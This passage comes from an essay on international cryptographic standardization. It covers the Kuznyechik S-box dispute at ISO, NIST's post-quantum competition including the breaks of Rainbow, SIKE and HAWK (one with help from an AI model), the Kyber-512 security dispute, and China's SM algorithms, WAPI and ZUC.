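In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) told ISO that the designers had found the S-box in 2007 by a pseudorandom search, keeping candidates that scored well on five criteria, such as resistance to differential cryptanalysis. They wrote, "No secret structure was enforced".

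By then outsiders had found structure in the table. In *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznechik and Stribob*, Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2015) showed how to compute it from smaller components. A second method followed. In *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*, Perrin presented a third, much simpler one, which he named TKlog.

Like the AES S-box, a TKlog treats bytes as elements of a number system with 256 members, which contains a smaller system of 16 members. Multiplying a non-zero byte by each of the 15 non-zero members of the smaller system gives a group of 15 bytes, and the 255 non-zero bytes divide into 17 such groups. π maps each of 16 groups to a set formed by adding one fixed byte to each of the same 15 members, whereas a random table would scatter the group's bytes.

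There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ways to arrange 256 numbers in a table, and only about 2⁸²·⁶ of them are TKlogs. Perrin's *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* puts the chance of drawing one at random at about 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹, comparable to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row. The designers did not stop at one draw, but even if they had searched through 2⁸⁰ tables, an enormous computation, the chance of finding a TKlog would have been at most 2⁻¹⁵²¹.

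The Russian delegates also argued that every S-box has some structure if one looks hard enough. This is true of complicated structures, but π has a description much shorter than its table, which almost no random table has, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. The designers' claim that they found π by random search is therefore not credible.

None of this amounts to a back door, and Perrin found no attack that uses the structure. He worries because a known method of hiding a back door needs an S-box that sends "fixed byte plus" sets to other "fixed byte plus" sets, and π has such sets in its output, though not in its input. Streebog's mixing step also interacts with both kinds of set in a way he did not fully understand.

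ISO's experts discussed Kuznyechik and Streebog in Tel Aviv in April 2019. *Meeting Report for the Discussion on Kuznyechik and Streebog* (Yoshida and Hammell, 2019) records that Denmark, Austria, Britain, the United States, France and Germany all wanted an explanation or more time. Vasily Shishkin, representing Russia, replied that the designers had not known of the structure and that nobody had shown an attack. He said Russia used the algorithms to protect its own classified information and that it would be "dumb" to put a vulnerability in them. The cryptographer Tanja Lange answered that the United States had recommended Dual EC for government use too. Her point was a good one, because a back door that needs a secret number is dangerous only to people whose enemies have the number.

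The experts agreed to study the question for six months. In Paris that October, the designer told Perrin that he had lost the program that generated the table. Dunkelman reports in *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization* that ISO cancelled the project at that meeting, and he lists anti-Russian bias among the Russian delegation's complaints. The same working group had rejected the NSA's ciphers eighteen months earlier, so bias is at best a partial explanation. Dunkelman said in Tel Aviv that he did not think anyone had put a back door in the design, but he wanted to know how the structure affected its security.

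Removing an algorithm from a standard is much harder than keeping it out. ISO published the hash function Streebog in October 2018, before Perrin's third result, and the standard that contains it, *IT Security techniques* (2018), remains in force after a review that ended in February 2026. ISO therefore recommends Streebog but refuses Kuznyechik, a cipher that uses the same unexplained table.

### Justifying every constant

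Cryptographers try to prevent such disputes by explaining how they chose any number in a design that could have been different. Preferably, they use a method that leaves little choice, such as the formula behind the AES S-box. A designer who prefers a random search can publish the program and its starting value, so that anyone can rerun it and get the same table. In Tel Aviv, Lange asked the Russian team to try to regenerate their table. Shishkin had said that publishing starting values was not common at the time, but Lange pointed out that designers were already open about their S-boxes during the AES competition.

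Designers can rig the explanation for their choices. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) considers an attacker who secretly knows that some elliptic curves are weak and wants one of them to become a standard. How hard this is depends largely on what justification the public will accept. Suppose one curve in a million is weak. The attacker can choose whether to start from the digits of π or √2, which hash function to use, and so on. Six such choices with ten respectable options each give a million ways to generate a curve, so the attacker can expect to find about one that produces a weak curve, and then present it as the natural choice.

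The defence is to fix the procedure before anyone can search through its results. Two rivals could also each choose a secret number, publish a fingerprint of it so that they couldn't change it later, and then hash the two numbers together.

A verification device would contain far more arbitrary choices than a cipher does, including the layout of its circuits and the thresholds of its sensors. Designers could derive some of these choices from a formula, but they would have to justify most of them with engineering reasons, which a suspicious reader cannot check just by repeating a calculation.

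### What a competition would have changed

The missing rationale for Simon and Speck is the easiest of these problems for a competition to fix. To enter under the AES rules, the NSA would have had to submit its own analysis of known attacks at the start.

Dual EC would probably have lost a competition on its merits. Bernstein and colleagues note that it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and that its output was measurably biased. It survived because NIST was standardizing several generators rather than choosing one winner, and could include a fourth to oblige the NSA. The process was still open to criticism. In March 2006 a Norwegian cryptographer sent NIST a paper calling the generator flawed, and in May two cryptographers in the Netherlands published a stronger attack. NIST standardized the generator in June without fixing the bias. An open call for criticism helps only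 if the judges are also required to answer it.

A competition would have helped Kuznyechik mainly by bringing outside scrutiny earlier. Outsiders found the structure in its S-box after Russia had adopted the cipher. When a French delegate asked whether the designers could replace the S-box, Shishkin said it would be very difficult, because Russia and other former Soviet countries had already standardized the algorithms. In a competition, attackers examine a design while its designers can still change it with some editing. This matters even more for chips, which nobody can edit after manufacture.

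A competition does much less to resolve distrust of a design's author. Simon and Speck received as much outside analysis as many competition entries do, but this did not reassure the delegates who thought the NSA might know more than the academics. The NSA avoided this problem in the AES competition by not entering, but excluding distrusted designers may not be practical for verification hardware. Few countries can design and make advanced chips, and most organizations with the skills to enter would come from the United States, China or one of their close partners.

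## NIST's post-quantum competition, 2016 to 2026

In December 2016, while still repairing the damage from Dual EC, NIST opened its largest contest yet. It called for *post-quantum algorithms*, which run on ordinary computers but should resist attack by both ordinary and quantum ones. They were needed because a big enough quantum computer would break the signatures and key-establishment schemes in common use, including the kind of exchange that Alice and Bob carried out with remainders. Block ciphers such as AES would be much less affected.

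The rules resembled those of the AES contest, except that NIST planned to choose several winners. Much of the mathematics was new, and NIST wanted standards that relied on different hard problems, so that a single discovery could not break them all.

### The rounds and the standards

By the deadline of November 30, 2017, NIST had received 82 submissions from 25 countries, about four times as many as for AES. It accepted 69 as complete. Cryptanalysts began analyzing them immediately, and NIST's *Round 1 Submissions* marks five as withdrawn by their designers.

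| Date | Stage | Designs left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Round 1 begins | 69 |
| January 2019 | Round 2 begins | 26, some of them mergers |
| July 2020 | Round 3 begins | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | First winners | 4 chosen, 4 kept for a fourth round |
| March 2025 | Fourth round ends | 1 more chosen |

The five winners are at different stages. NIST published the first three standards on August 13, 2024.

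| Winner | Purpose | Hard problem | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber | Key establishment | Lattices | FIPS 203, final |
| Dilithium | Signatures | Lattices | FIPS 204, final |
| SPHINCS+ | Signatures | Hash functions | FIPS 205, final |
| Falcon | Signatures | Lattices | FIPS 206, in development |
| HQC | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes | FIPS 207, in development |

A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problem is usually to find a point very close to a given one. Kyber was the only key-establishment scheme among the first winners, so NIST chose HQC as a backup in case someone breaks lattice-based cryptography. In March 2025, NIST expected to publish a draft HQC standard in about a year and the final version in 2027. Falcon's draft standard has taken longer than planned. Perlner told a NIST conference in 2025, in *FIPS 206 Status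 Update*, that the draft was basically written and awaiting approval, but in June 2026 NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* still listed it as in development.

Two of the three winning signature schemes rely on lattices, and the third produces long signatures. In September 2022 NIST therefore opened a second call, for signatures only. NIST received 50 submissions and accepted 40. PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025) lists 28 countries of origin, including China but not Russia. NIST kept 14 designs in October 2024 and nine in May 2026. In *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), it forecast about two more years of review.

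Eight candidates remain in the third round: FAEST, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. The ninth, HAWK, lasted less than eleven weeks in that round. In a February 2026 comment, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, Le announced an attack that lowers the security of eight of SNOVA's eleven proposed versions. NIST advanced SNOVA anyway, and it lets every team adjust its design between rounds.

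### Rainbow, February 2022

Rainbow was one of three signature finalists. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published it in 2005, so cryptanalysts had about seventeen years to break it.

A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. The smallest version from the second round has 64 equations in 96 unknowns, and each unknown takes one of 16 values. Nobody can solve a random system of that size, but the signer can solve this one because they know a hidden set of vectors on which all the equations equal zero. An attacker who finds one of these vectors can work out the rest of the key fairly easily.

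Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research in Zurich, found a fast way to look for one. The attacker picks any vector and works out how the public equations change when it is added to the unknowns. This gives 64 new equations that are *linear*, with no squares or products. For about one starting vector in 16, some special vector satisfies all of them. Each linear equation eliminates one unknown, so the 64 quadratic equations are left with only 32 unknowns, and a laptop can solve them. If the attempt fails, the attacker picks another starting vector.

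Beullens's paper, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, described an attack that broke the smallest second-round version of Rainbow in an average of 53 hours. Rainbow's designers had slightly enlarged that version for the third round, but the attack still left it well short of its security target, and NIST did not select Rainbow.

Rainbow was a more efficient elaboration of an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), and the attack exploits the extra structure that Rainbow added for efficiency. UOV itself is one of the eight remaining signature candidates. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists both Beullens and Ding on the UOV team.

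### SIKE, July 2022

SIKE had the smallest keys of any key-establishment candidate. It used *isogenies*, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Alice starts at a public curve, follows a secret chain of isogenies and publishes the curve where she ends up. Bob does the same with his own chain. To arrive at a common key, each must also publish where their secret chain sends certain agreed points.

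Cryptographers had long been uneasy about those extra points, but for a decade nobody could use them against SIKE. The best attack barely improved after David Jao and Luca De Feo published the underlying method in 2011. Researchers later concluded that the attack needed more computing resources than they had assumed, so in 2019 the SIKE team offered smaller keys.

On July 5, 2022, NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, released a program that recovered the secret key. They used a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani about when two elliptic curves can be glued together into a more complicated surface and split apart again. An attacker can guess one stretch of Alice's secret chain and use the published points to build the corresponding surface. The surface splits if the guess is right and almost never does otherwise, so the attacker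 can confirm the chain piece by piece. The program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, and the largest in less than a day.

Bigger keys would not have repaired SIKE. SQIsign still uses isogenies but does not publish the points that the attack on SIKE relied on. Three people from the SIKE team, including De Feo, now work on SQIsign.

An algorithm's security margin is measured against known attacks, so it gives little warning of new ones. The margin of AES has barely shrunk in a quarter of a century, but SIKE's apparent margin was large and, if anything, growing until a new attack suddenly eliminated it.

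### HAWK, July 2026

HAWK attracted NIST because it signs quickly and needs only whole-number arithmetic. It hides the simplest lattice, which consists of all points with whole-number coordinates.

In two dimensions, this lattice is the grid on squared paper. Adding and subtracting copies of the steps (2,1) and (1,1) can reach every crossing. Suppose the signer keeps the steps secret and publishes only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3. An attacker can subtract the second step from the first and calculate the squared length of the result as 5 − 2×3 + 2 = 1. The result must therefore be a step along one side of a square, which the published numbers were meant to hide. HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, publishes the same kind of information about a lattice in 1,024 dimensions, where nobody knows a quick way to find the right combinations.

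Any unexpected symmetry in the disguised lattice would help an attacker. In 2024 Hengyi Luo and three colleagues in China found one that undermined an assumption behind HAWK's proof that signatures cannot be forged, and the designers amended the assumption. In 2025 van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, proved that an attacker who knew a further symmetry could find the key by solving a problem of half the size, though they knew of none. Mattsson, in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), quotes NIST's view that HAWK's main challenge would be "a more complete understanding" of its relatively novel assumptions.

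Claude Mythos Preview found the missing piece, as Straznickas and Weis explain in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK groups its coordinates into polynomials in a number written ζ. The attack uses the symmetry that replaces ζ with −ζ, which turns 3 + ζ + 4ζ² + ζ³ into 3 − ζ + 4ζ² − ζ³. Earlier attackers had worked with a different symmetry, complex conjugation. The new attack on HAWK-512 has three steps:

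1. Flip the sign of ζ throughout the secret key, and let V stand for the matrix that turns the original key into the flipped one. The attacker does not know V, but can compute from the public key a set of linear equations that V must satisfy. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with 512 dimensions instead of 1,024, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
2. Search for the shortest vectors. The new lattice has such a regular shape that the attacker only ever has to solve the problem in blocks of 257 dimensions. HAWK's designers had assumed 452, and the cost grows exponentially with this number.
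3. Use V to obtain the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had asked for, and follow their method to a key that signs as well as the original.

| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The last two rows count *gates*, or elementary operations on bits. The first row uses a simpler measure and can't be compared with them. The designers provided HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version, as a target, and Straznickas and Weis recovered the keys of two examples. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Breaking the two larger versions is still far from practical, but HAWK-512 now falls well short of NIST's minimum, the strength of AES-128, which NIST puts at 2¹⁴³ gates.

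The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. According to Anthropic, the one researcher involved had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organizing the project. Two copies of the model worked on the decisive idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other continued and showed that it worked.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. They could have restored its strength by doubling the key size, but then it would have been no better than its competitors.

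Accounts differ somewhat on how much credit the model deserves. Cryptography Engineering stresses that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Van Gent thinks a single modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later the same week, as Leiden University reports in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). These accounts offer contest organizers little reassurance, because experts had examined HAWK for two review rounds with most of the pieces already available, and then someone from outside the field put them together in less than a week of computing.

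### False alarms

Organizers also have to deal with attacks that do not work. On June 25, 2026, Cong Ling and three colleagues published a far more damaging claim, that an attacker could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time. Had they been right, even much larger keys would not have helped. Their argument rested on four unproved assumptions, which they called very plausible.

Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes testing the claim over two days with the help of AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version with dimension 8, and in none of 51 attempts at dimension 16. The error was in the fourth assumption, and Saarinen published a rebuttal ten days after the original paper. Ling later told NIST's forum that AI had been faster than his group at finding both the real attack and the error in theirs.

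A bigger scare had come in April 2024, when Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University in Beijing announced a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. The same day, forum user D P asked in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) how much risk it posed to current algorithms. Chen's result did not cover Kyber's exact settings, but an improved version might have. Eight days after the announcement, two researchers independently found an error that Chen could not fix.

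The HAWK break caused no such uncertainty, because anyone could run the program on HAWK-256 and get a working key. Organizers of a hardware contest could copy this by requiring each entrant to supply a weakened device along with the real one, so that attackers could demonstrate their attacks on a device they can break.

### How often candidates fail

In *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023), Daniel J. Bernstein, who helped design several of the candidates, counted a design as broken if its smallest proposed version had turned out to be easier to attack than AES-128. By that test, 33 of the 69 first-round designs (48%) had been broken.

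Many of those were weak entries that were broken within months, as some will be in any contest. The later failures matter more. Of the 48 designs that nobody had broken by the end of the first round, 12 (25%) have been broken since, as have 36% of the designs that NIST chose for the second round. Surviving to a late stage gives only limited assurance of security. Rainbow, SIKE and the signature scheme GeMSS were all among the 15 designs left in July 2020 and were broken later.

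NIST's own picks failed more often than the unbroken designs in general. This may be partly because likely standards attract more attacks than other candidates. The other likely reason is the pursuit of speed and small size. Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK all stood out for efficiency, which their designers achieved by adding structure or revealing information that an attacker could eventually use. Ducas says the HAWK team pushed for maximum efficiency, knew this was risky and went one step too far. A contest that rewards performance will push its entrants towards such risks.

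Failure rates like these make it hard to defend treating a design as secure because it has survived several years of public review. They do not mean that Kyber has a one-in-four chance of being broken, since it has survived every round and relies on a problem that cryptanalysts have attacked since 2005. How much confidence survival justifies depends on how old the underlying idea is and how many capable attackers have tried to break it. AI models have just made it much easier to add capable attackers, so a design that survives the next few years will deserve more confidence than HAWK did in May 2026.

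Many web browsers already use Kyber, although its security is not certain, and combine it with an older elliptic-curve scheme so that an attacker has to break both. A verification device could similarly sign each reading with two algorithms, one trusted by each side, so that a forger would have to break both.

### The dispute over Kyber-512

Kyber comes in three sizes. The smallest, Kyber-512, has to be at least as hard to break as AES-128. The most bitter argument of the contest was about whether it met that requirement.

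In April 2022 MATZOV, a cryptography unit of the Israeli army, published an improved attack on lattice schemes. It estimated that breaking Kyber-512 would take around 2¹³⁷ gates, fewer than the 2¹⁴³ for AES-128. Daniel Apon of the MITRE Corporation pointed out on NIST's forum, in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack*, that Kyber's designers had themselves published a range of possible corrections to their estimate, both upward and downward.

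NIST replied that counting gates leaves out the work of memory access. The attack constantly looks things up in an enormous memory, and moving data across it takes substantial resources. In *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* (2022), NIST's team concluded that Kyber-512 met its target under realistic assumptions about memory access, but acknowledged that there could be different views. NIST estimated that memory access had to add only 6 bits to the attack's difficulty, a factor of 64, and a low-end estimate of what it added was about 20 bits.

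Bernstein replied in October 2023 that NIST had greatly exaggerated Kyber-512's strength by multiplying two amounts of work that it should have added. Suppose one step of an attack needs a million bit operations, plus a memory lookup that takes as much work as a billion more. Adding the two gives about a billion operations, while multiplying them gives a million billion. Dustin Moody, who leads the project at NIST, answered that the agency disagreed with the analysis and that the science was not settled. *Structure of memory access in sieving* (Schanck, 2023) also defended NIST's premise that the attack accesses memory without any pattern. Schanck is one of Kyber's designers, and Bernstein had submitted a competing scheme, NTRU Prime.

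Ducas and Pulles argued in 2023 that MATZOV's estimate depended on an assumption that fails, which helps Kyber. But in 2025 Ziyu Zhao, Jintai Ding and Bo-Yin Yang published a version of the *sieve*, the memory-intensive step, that reads its data in orderly streams. This weakens NIST's premise. Their program evidently works, since Straznickas and Weis used it to break HAWK-256.

Nobody can perform 2¹³⁷ operations, so the dispute has no practical effect on anyone's messages. NIST standardized Kyber-512 but recommends the next size up as the default. However, NIST damaged the process by settling how much memory should count only after a new attack appeared to push a favoured candidate below NIST's threshold. The decision may well have been right, but a state that already suspected the judges would still see them changing the measurement to suit the result. As with the choice of constants, the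 remedy is to fix the method in advance.

Bernstein suspected NSA influence as well as bad arithmetic. In March 2022 he requested NIST's records of its dealings with the NSA on the project, and in August he sued because NIST had not produced them. The records he eventually obtained include a 2016 list of the post-quantum team that includes several NSA employees. NIST says it consulted the NSA but made the decisions itself.

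No evidence has emerged that the NSA weakened Kyber. The agency requires the largest size, Kyber-1024, for its own classified systems, which suggests that it trusts the design but does not amount to an endorsement of the smaller Kyber-512. NIST's rules after Dual EC allowed it to take the NSA's advice. But NIST had also promised transparency, and an outsider should not have had to sue to learn who was on the team.

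### Chinese participation

No team based mainly in China entered the AES contest, but such teams submitted at least three of the 69 first-round post-quantum designs: LAC, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences; KCL, led by Yunlei Zhao of Fudan University; and Lepton, by Yu Yu and Jiang Zhang. There was some overlap with Western teams. Zhenfei Zhang, for example, worked on both LAC and Falcon.

LAC went furthest, storing each number in a single byte. This keeps keys short but makes decryption errors more likely, so LAC adds an error-correcting code to repair them. Cryptanalysts found ways to learn about the key from the errors that remained. LAC reached the second round, and NIST dropped it in July 2020.

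Ding's part is harder to assign to a country. Born in China, he was at the University of Cincinnati when the contest began and later moved to Tsinghua. He worked on three first-round candidates, Rainbow, Gui and Ding Key Exchange, and is now on the UOV and SNOVA teams. He also held an American patent that might have covered Kyber, and NIST negotiated a licence to it so that people could use the standard freely. He has been just as active in attacking candidates. He and his colleagues forged a signature in LUOV, a second-round candidate, in under 210 minutes. He also helped find the attack that ended GeMSS's chances, and that attack applies to the whole family of schemes that includes his own Gui.

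Other Chinese researchers have worked on public challenge problems, small lattice puzzles used to test how well attacks perform in practice. Wenwen Xia and colleagues, from Xidian University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere, solved five that the Technical University of Darmstadt had posted.

This is better evidence than the AES contest could provide that cryptographers from rival states will join one competition and check each other's work. Chen's failed algorithm and Luo's successful attack on HAWK were both judged on their merits. But the selection itself was not open. NIST's staff chose every winner, with advice from the NSA and, as far as anyone has disclosed, none from a Chinese agency.

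## China's SM algorithms and their path into international standards

Chinese cryptographers could enter NIST's contests, but a Chinese power company or government office cannot simply adopt the winning algorithms, because Chinese rules steer important computer systems towards the country's own SM algorithms. SM stands for *shangmi*, "commercial cryptography", which in Chinese law means any cryptography for information that is not a state secret.

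| Algorithm | What it does | Nearest Western algorithm | ISO/IEC standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Signatures, key exchange and encryption with an elliptic curve | ECDSA and ECDH on the P-256 curve | Signatures, November 2018 |
| SM3 | 256-bit hash | SHA-256 | October 2018 |
| SM4 | Block cipher | AES-128 | 2021 |
| SM9 | Signatures, key exchange and encryption with a name as the public key | Boneh–Franklin encryption | Signatures, November 2018; encryption, 2021 |
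| ZUC | Stream cipher | SNOW 3G | 2020 |

Most of these would look familiar to a Western cryptographer. SM3 has the same output length as SHA-256 and much the same construction. Its lead designer, Wang Xiaoyun, had become famous in 2004 and 2005 for breaking MD5 and finding an attack on SHA-1, two American hash functions used worldwide. ZUC is a *stream cipher*, which stretches a key into a long sequence of random-looking bits and combines them with the message one bit at a time.

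Unlike the other SM algorithms, SM9 lets a sender use the recipient's email address as the public key, so nobody has to look keys up. But a central authority computes everyone's private keys, and could read their messages or forge their signatures. If a verification device signed its reports with SM9, whoever ran that authority could forge the reports.

### The law on commercial cryptography

In 1999, China's State Council issued regulations that classed commercial cryptographic technology as a state secret. Only government-designated firms could make encryption products, and organizations could use only products approved by the state cryptography agency.

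The Cryptography Law, in force since January 1, 2020, loosened the rules. It requires officials to treat foreign-invested companies equally and forbids them to force technology transfers or demand source code. State secrets are protected by "core" and "ordinary" cryptography, which the state controls tightly. Commercial cryptography, the third class, protects other information. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and banking networks, must use commercial cryptography where laws or regulations require it, and must have that use assessed. Commercial cryptography products that bear on national security or the public interest need testing and certification before sale. Revised State Council regulations added details in July 2023.

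The pressure to use the SM algorithms comes from technical standards and certification rules under the law, which does not name any algorithms. *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (Yang, 2021) reported that the algorithms were becoming mandatory in China.

China reserves other cryptography for its state secrets, which limits how much the SM algorithms can reassure a foreign state. The NSA approved AES for top secret American information, so a weakness in AES would harm the United States itself. A weakness in SM4 would still expose Chinese banks and utilities, which gives China a real but smaller reason not to plant one.

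### WAPI, 2003 to 2006

China first tried to make foreign companies adopt one of its ciphers while the 1999 secrecy rule was still in force. It had a sound complaint about Wi-Fi's security. Researchers had broken WEP, Wi-Fi's original encryption, in 2001, and the IEEE, the engineering association that maintains the Wi-Fi standard, was still working on a replacement called 802.11i. China's alternative was the Wireless LAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure (WAPI).

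According to a timeline by Ann Rollins, of an American technology trade association, China issued two wireless standards in May 2003 that were to become compulsory on December 1. In November it postponed the date to June 2004, and in December it listed the Chinese companies that foreign manufacturers would have to work through.

WAPI depended on the cipher now called SM4. Eastwood said at an American standards conference that China had disclosed it only to selected domestic manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE. Tse's later history of the cipher dates its first publication to the 2003 standard, but foreign manufacturers evidently could not get it from there. Cromer writes in *China's WAPI Policy* that a foreign company needed a licence from one of about two dozen designated Chinese firms. These firms were potential competitors, and could charge a high price or ask for the foreign company's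 own technology in return.

Intel announced in March 2004 that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. The same month, the US trade representative and the secretaries of state and commerce protested in a joint letter. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations reads the letter as an implicit threat to take the case to the World Trade Organization (WTO). On April 21, after a day of talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi announced an indefinite delay of WAPI, as Network Computing's *China Backs Off WAPI Proposal* (2004) reported.

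China then submitted WAPI to ISO in October 2005 for a fast-track ballot alongside 802.11i. It released WAPI's cipher in January 2006, and voting closed in early March, so outside cryptographers had about two months to study a cipher that its designers had kept secret for years.

WAPI lost the ISO vote heavily. InformationWeek reported that 22% of ISO's members supported it and 86% supported 802.11i. CERNET, China's education and research network, put the count at eight votes to 24. Some members said WAPI's development had been relatively closed. *ISO Says "No" to WAPI, China is Not Amused* reprints a statement in which the Chinese group behind WAPI called the result "unjust" and blamed unethical behaviour by the IEEE.

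The vote was poor evidence about the cipher, because members were choosing between complete wireless standards, one of which was already well established. China resubmitted WAPI in 2009 and withdrew it in 2011. In 2009, Chinese regulators also began allowing phones with Wi-Fi if they supported WAPI as well. Manufacturers added WAPI support, but hardly anyone uses it.

### ZUC, 2009 to 2011

The research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that worked on SM4 also designed ZUC. This time, foreigners could examine the cipher before anyone had to build it into a product.

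3GPP, the international body that writes mobile-phone standards, had two sets of algorithms for fourth-generation networks, one using SNOW 3G and the other AES. In May 2009 its security group agreed to add a third, designed in China so that the Chinese authorities would permit its use there. *Specification of the 3GPP Confidentiality and Integrity Algorithms 128-EEA3 & 128-EIA3* (2011), from SAGE, the expert group on algorithms at the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes the review of the Chinese set.

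SAGE examined the design and received reports from two paid academic teams, one of which included Vincent Rijmen, a designer of AES. Then it invited the public to attack the design. SAGE wanted a high security margin and a clear reason for every component, as well as the absence of a practical attack. The NSA's designers later declined to give such reasons for Speck.

The paid teams reported in May on the January 2010 version. The designers made two small changes in June, and the public phase began in August. By the end of December, outsiders had found three flaws.

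One flaw was in how ZUC starts up. Before it encrypts, ZUC mixes the secret key with an *initialization vector*, a public number that changes with every message. Under the same key, two different vectors must never lead to the same internal state. Otherwise two messages may be encrypted with the same stream of bits, and an eavesdropper who combines the encrypted messages can cancel the stream out and learn how the originals differ.

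ZUC's memory cells hold numbers from 1 to 2³¹ − 1, with the largest standing for zero. The start-up combined two such numbers by *exclusive or*, which writes a 1 wherever their binary digits differ, and replaced a result of 0 with the largest number. In three-bit cells, where the largest number is 7, combining 5 with 5 gives 0, which becomes 7, but combining 5 with 2 also gives 7, so the result no longer shows whether the second number was 5 or 2. Adding the numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7 avoids this, since 5 + 5 leaves 3 and 5 + 2 leaves 0.

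Hongjun Wu announced at a conference in December 2010 that the stream cipher ZUC could produce identical keystreams from two different initialization vectors. In *Differential Attacks Against Stream Cipher ZUC* (2012), Wu, Huang and colleagues calculated that this would happen for about one key in 43,000.

Bing Sun and colleagues found another way the cipher's start-up lost information. The designers had introduced this flaw in June, through a change meant to resist an attack that a student was investigating. The student's attack turned out to depend on a false assumption, so the change had weakened the cipher without any benefit. Thomas Fuhr and colleagues broke the companion algorithm that detects altered messages by showing how to forge its 32-bit check value.

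The designers replaced the exclusive or with addition, reversed the June change and corrected the check value. SAGE's report includes a proof that the new start-up procedure never merges two keys. SAGE still asked for roughly six more months of public review and a second workshop in Beijing, which revealed no serious problems. By the time of SAGE's final report on September 9, 2011, 3GPP's security group had agreed to adopt ZUC, and nobody had manufactured a phone containing the faulty version.

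The steps that Wu and Fuhr attacked were already in the January version, so seven paid experts and SAGE's own task force had reviewed them without getting them fixed. Outsiders found the attacks in less than five months. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of the public phase of open competitions, because the same design had just been through a careful private review by some of the best people in the field.

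3GPP wanted the third set of algorithms to differ enough from the others that one discovery would not break two of them. SAGE admitted that ZUC was uncomfortably similar to SNOW 3G, but accepted it because the main purpose of the third set was to include an algorithm that China would permit.

A similar review could work for some parts of a verification device, but ZUC's reviewers had an easier question. They had to decide whether the cipher was safe to include as an option, and a European operator that disliked it could keep using AES. The United States would have no such alternative if it distrusted the only device in a Chinese data centre.

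### Public attacks on SM4

SM4 has 32 rounds, but each one replaces only a quarter of the 128-bit block. *A Lightweight ISA Extension for AES and SM4* (2020) therefore groups them into eight full rounds of four steps each, which allows a fairer comparison with the ten rounds of AES-128.

A differential attack published in 2011 reached 23 of SM4's 32 rounds. It required 2¹¹⁸ chosen blocks and 2¹²⁶·⁷ encryptions, less than a threefold saving over trying every key. *Improved Linear Attacks on the Chinese Block Cipher Standard* (Liu and Chen, 2013) attacked the same number of rounds faster using *linear cryptanalysis*, which looks for sums of input, output and key bits that are slightly more likely to be even than odd. *New Linear Cryptanalysis of Chinese Commercial Block Cipher* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to 24 rounds, the most anyone had reached. In April 2025,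 Li and Sun (2025) announced a differential attack that uses slightly more data than earlier 23-round attacks but less time and memory.

An attack on 24 of SM4's 32 rounds leaves a security margin of a quarter of the rounds. The margin for AES-128 is three rounds in ten. By this rough measure, the two ciphers have similar margins, and neither is in practical danger.

SM4 and AES differ mainly in how much scrutiny they have received. Li and Sun note in *Exploring the Optimal Differential Characteristics of SM4* that the cipher's precise differential properties remained unknown for over twenty years after its release, even though differential cryptanalysis is one of the first things a cryptographer tries on a new cipher. SM4 never went through a contest that would have drawn people to the question, so its survival is somewhat weaker evidence of security than that of AES.

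### Acceptance at ISO

ISO's experts cancelled the NSA's ciphers in April 2018, but they were evidently willing to accept some algorithms from distrusted governments. SM3 entered the international hash standard that October, in the same edition as Russia's Streebog. The signature schemes of SM2 and SM9 followed in November, ZUC in 2020 and SM4 in 2021.

The conventional design of the SM algorithms probably helped them become international standards. The Chinese government published SM4's S-box as a bare table, as Russia did with Kuznyechik's, but outsiders found a familiar formula behind it. It uses the same reciprocal as AES, with different simple steps before and after.

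The resemblance also lets hardware support both ciphers with little extra circuitry. *A Lightweight ISA Extension for AES and SM4* describes a design in which the two ciphers' S-boxes share a core, and SM4 needs only 65 logic gates of its own around it.

### Autonomy or market protection

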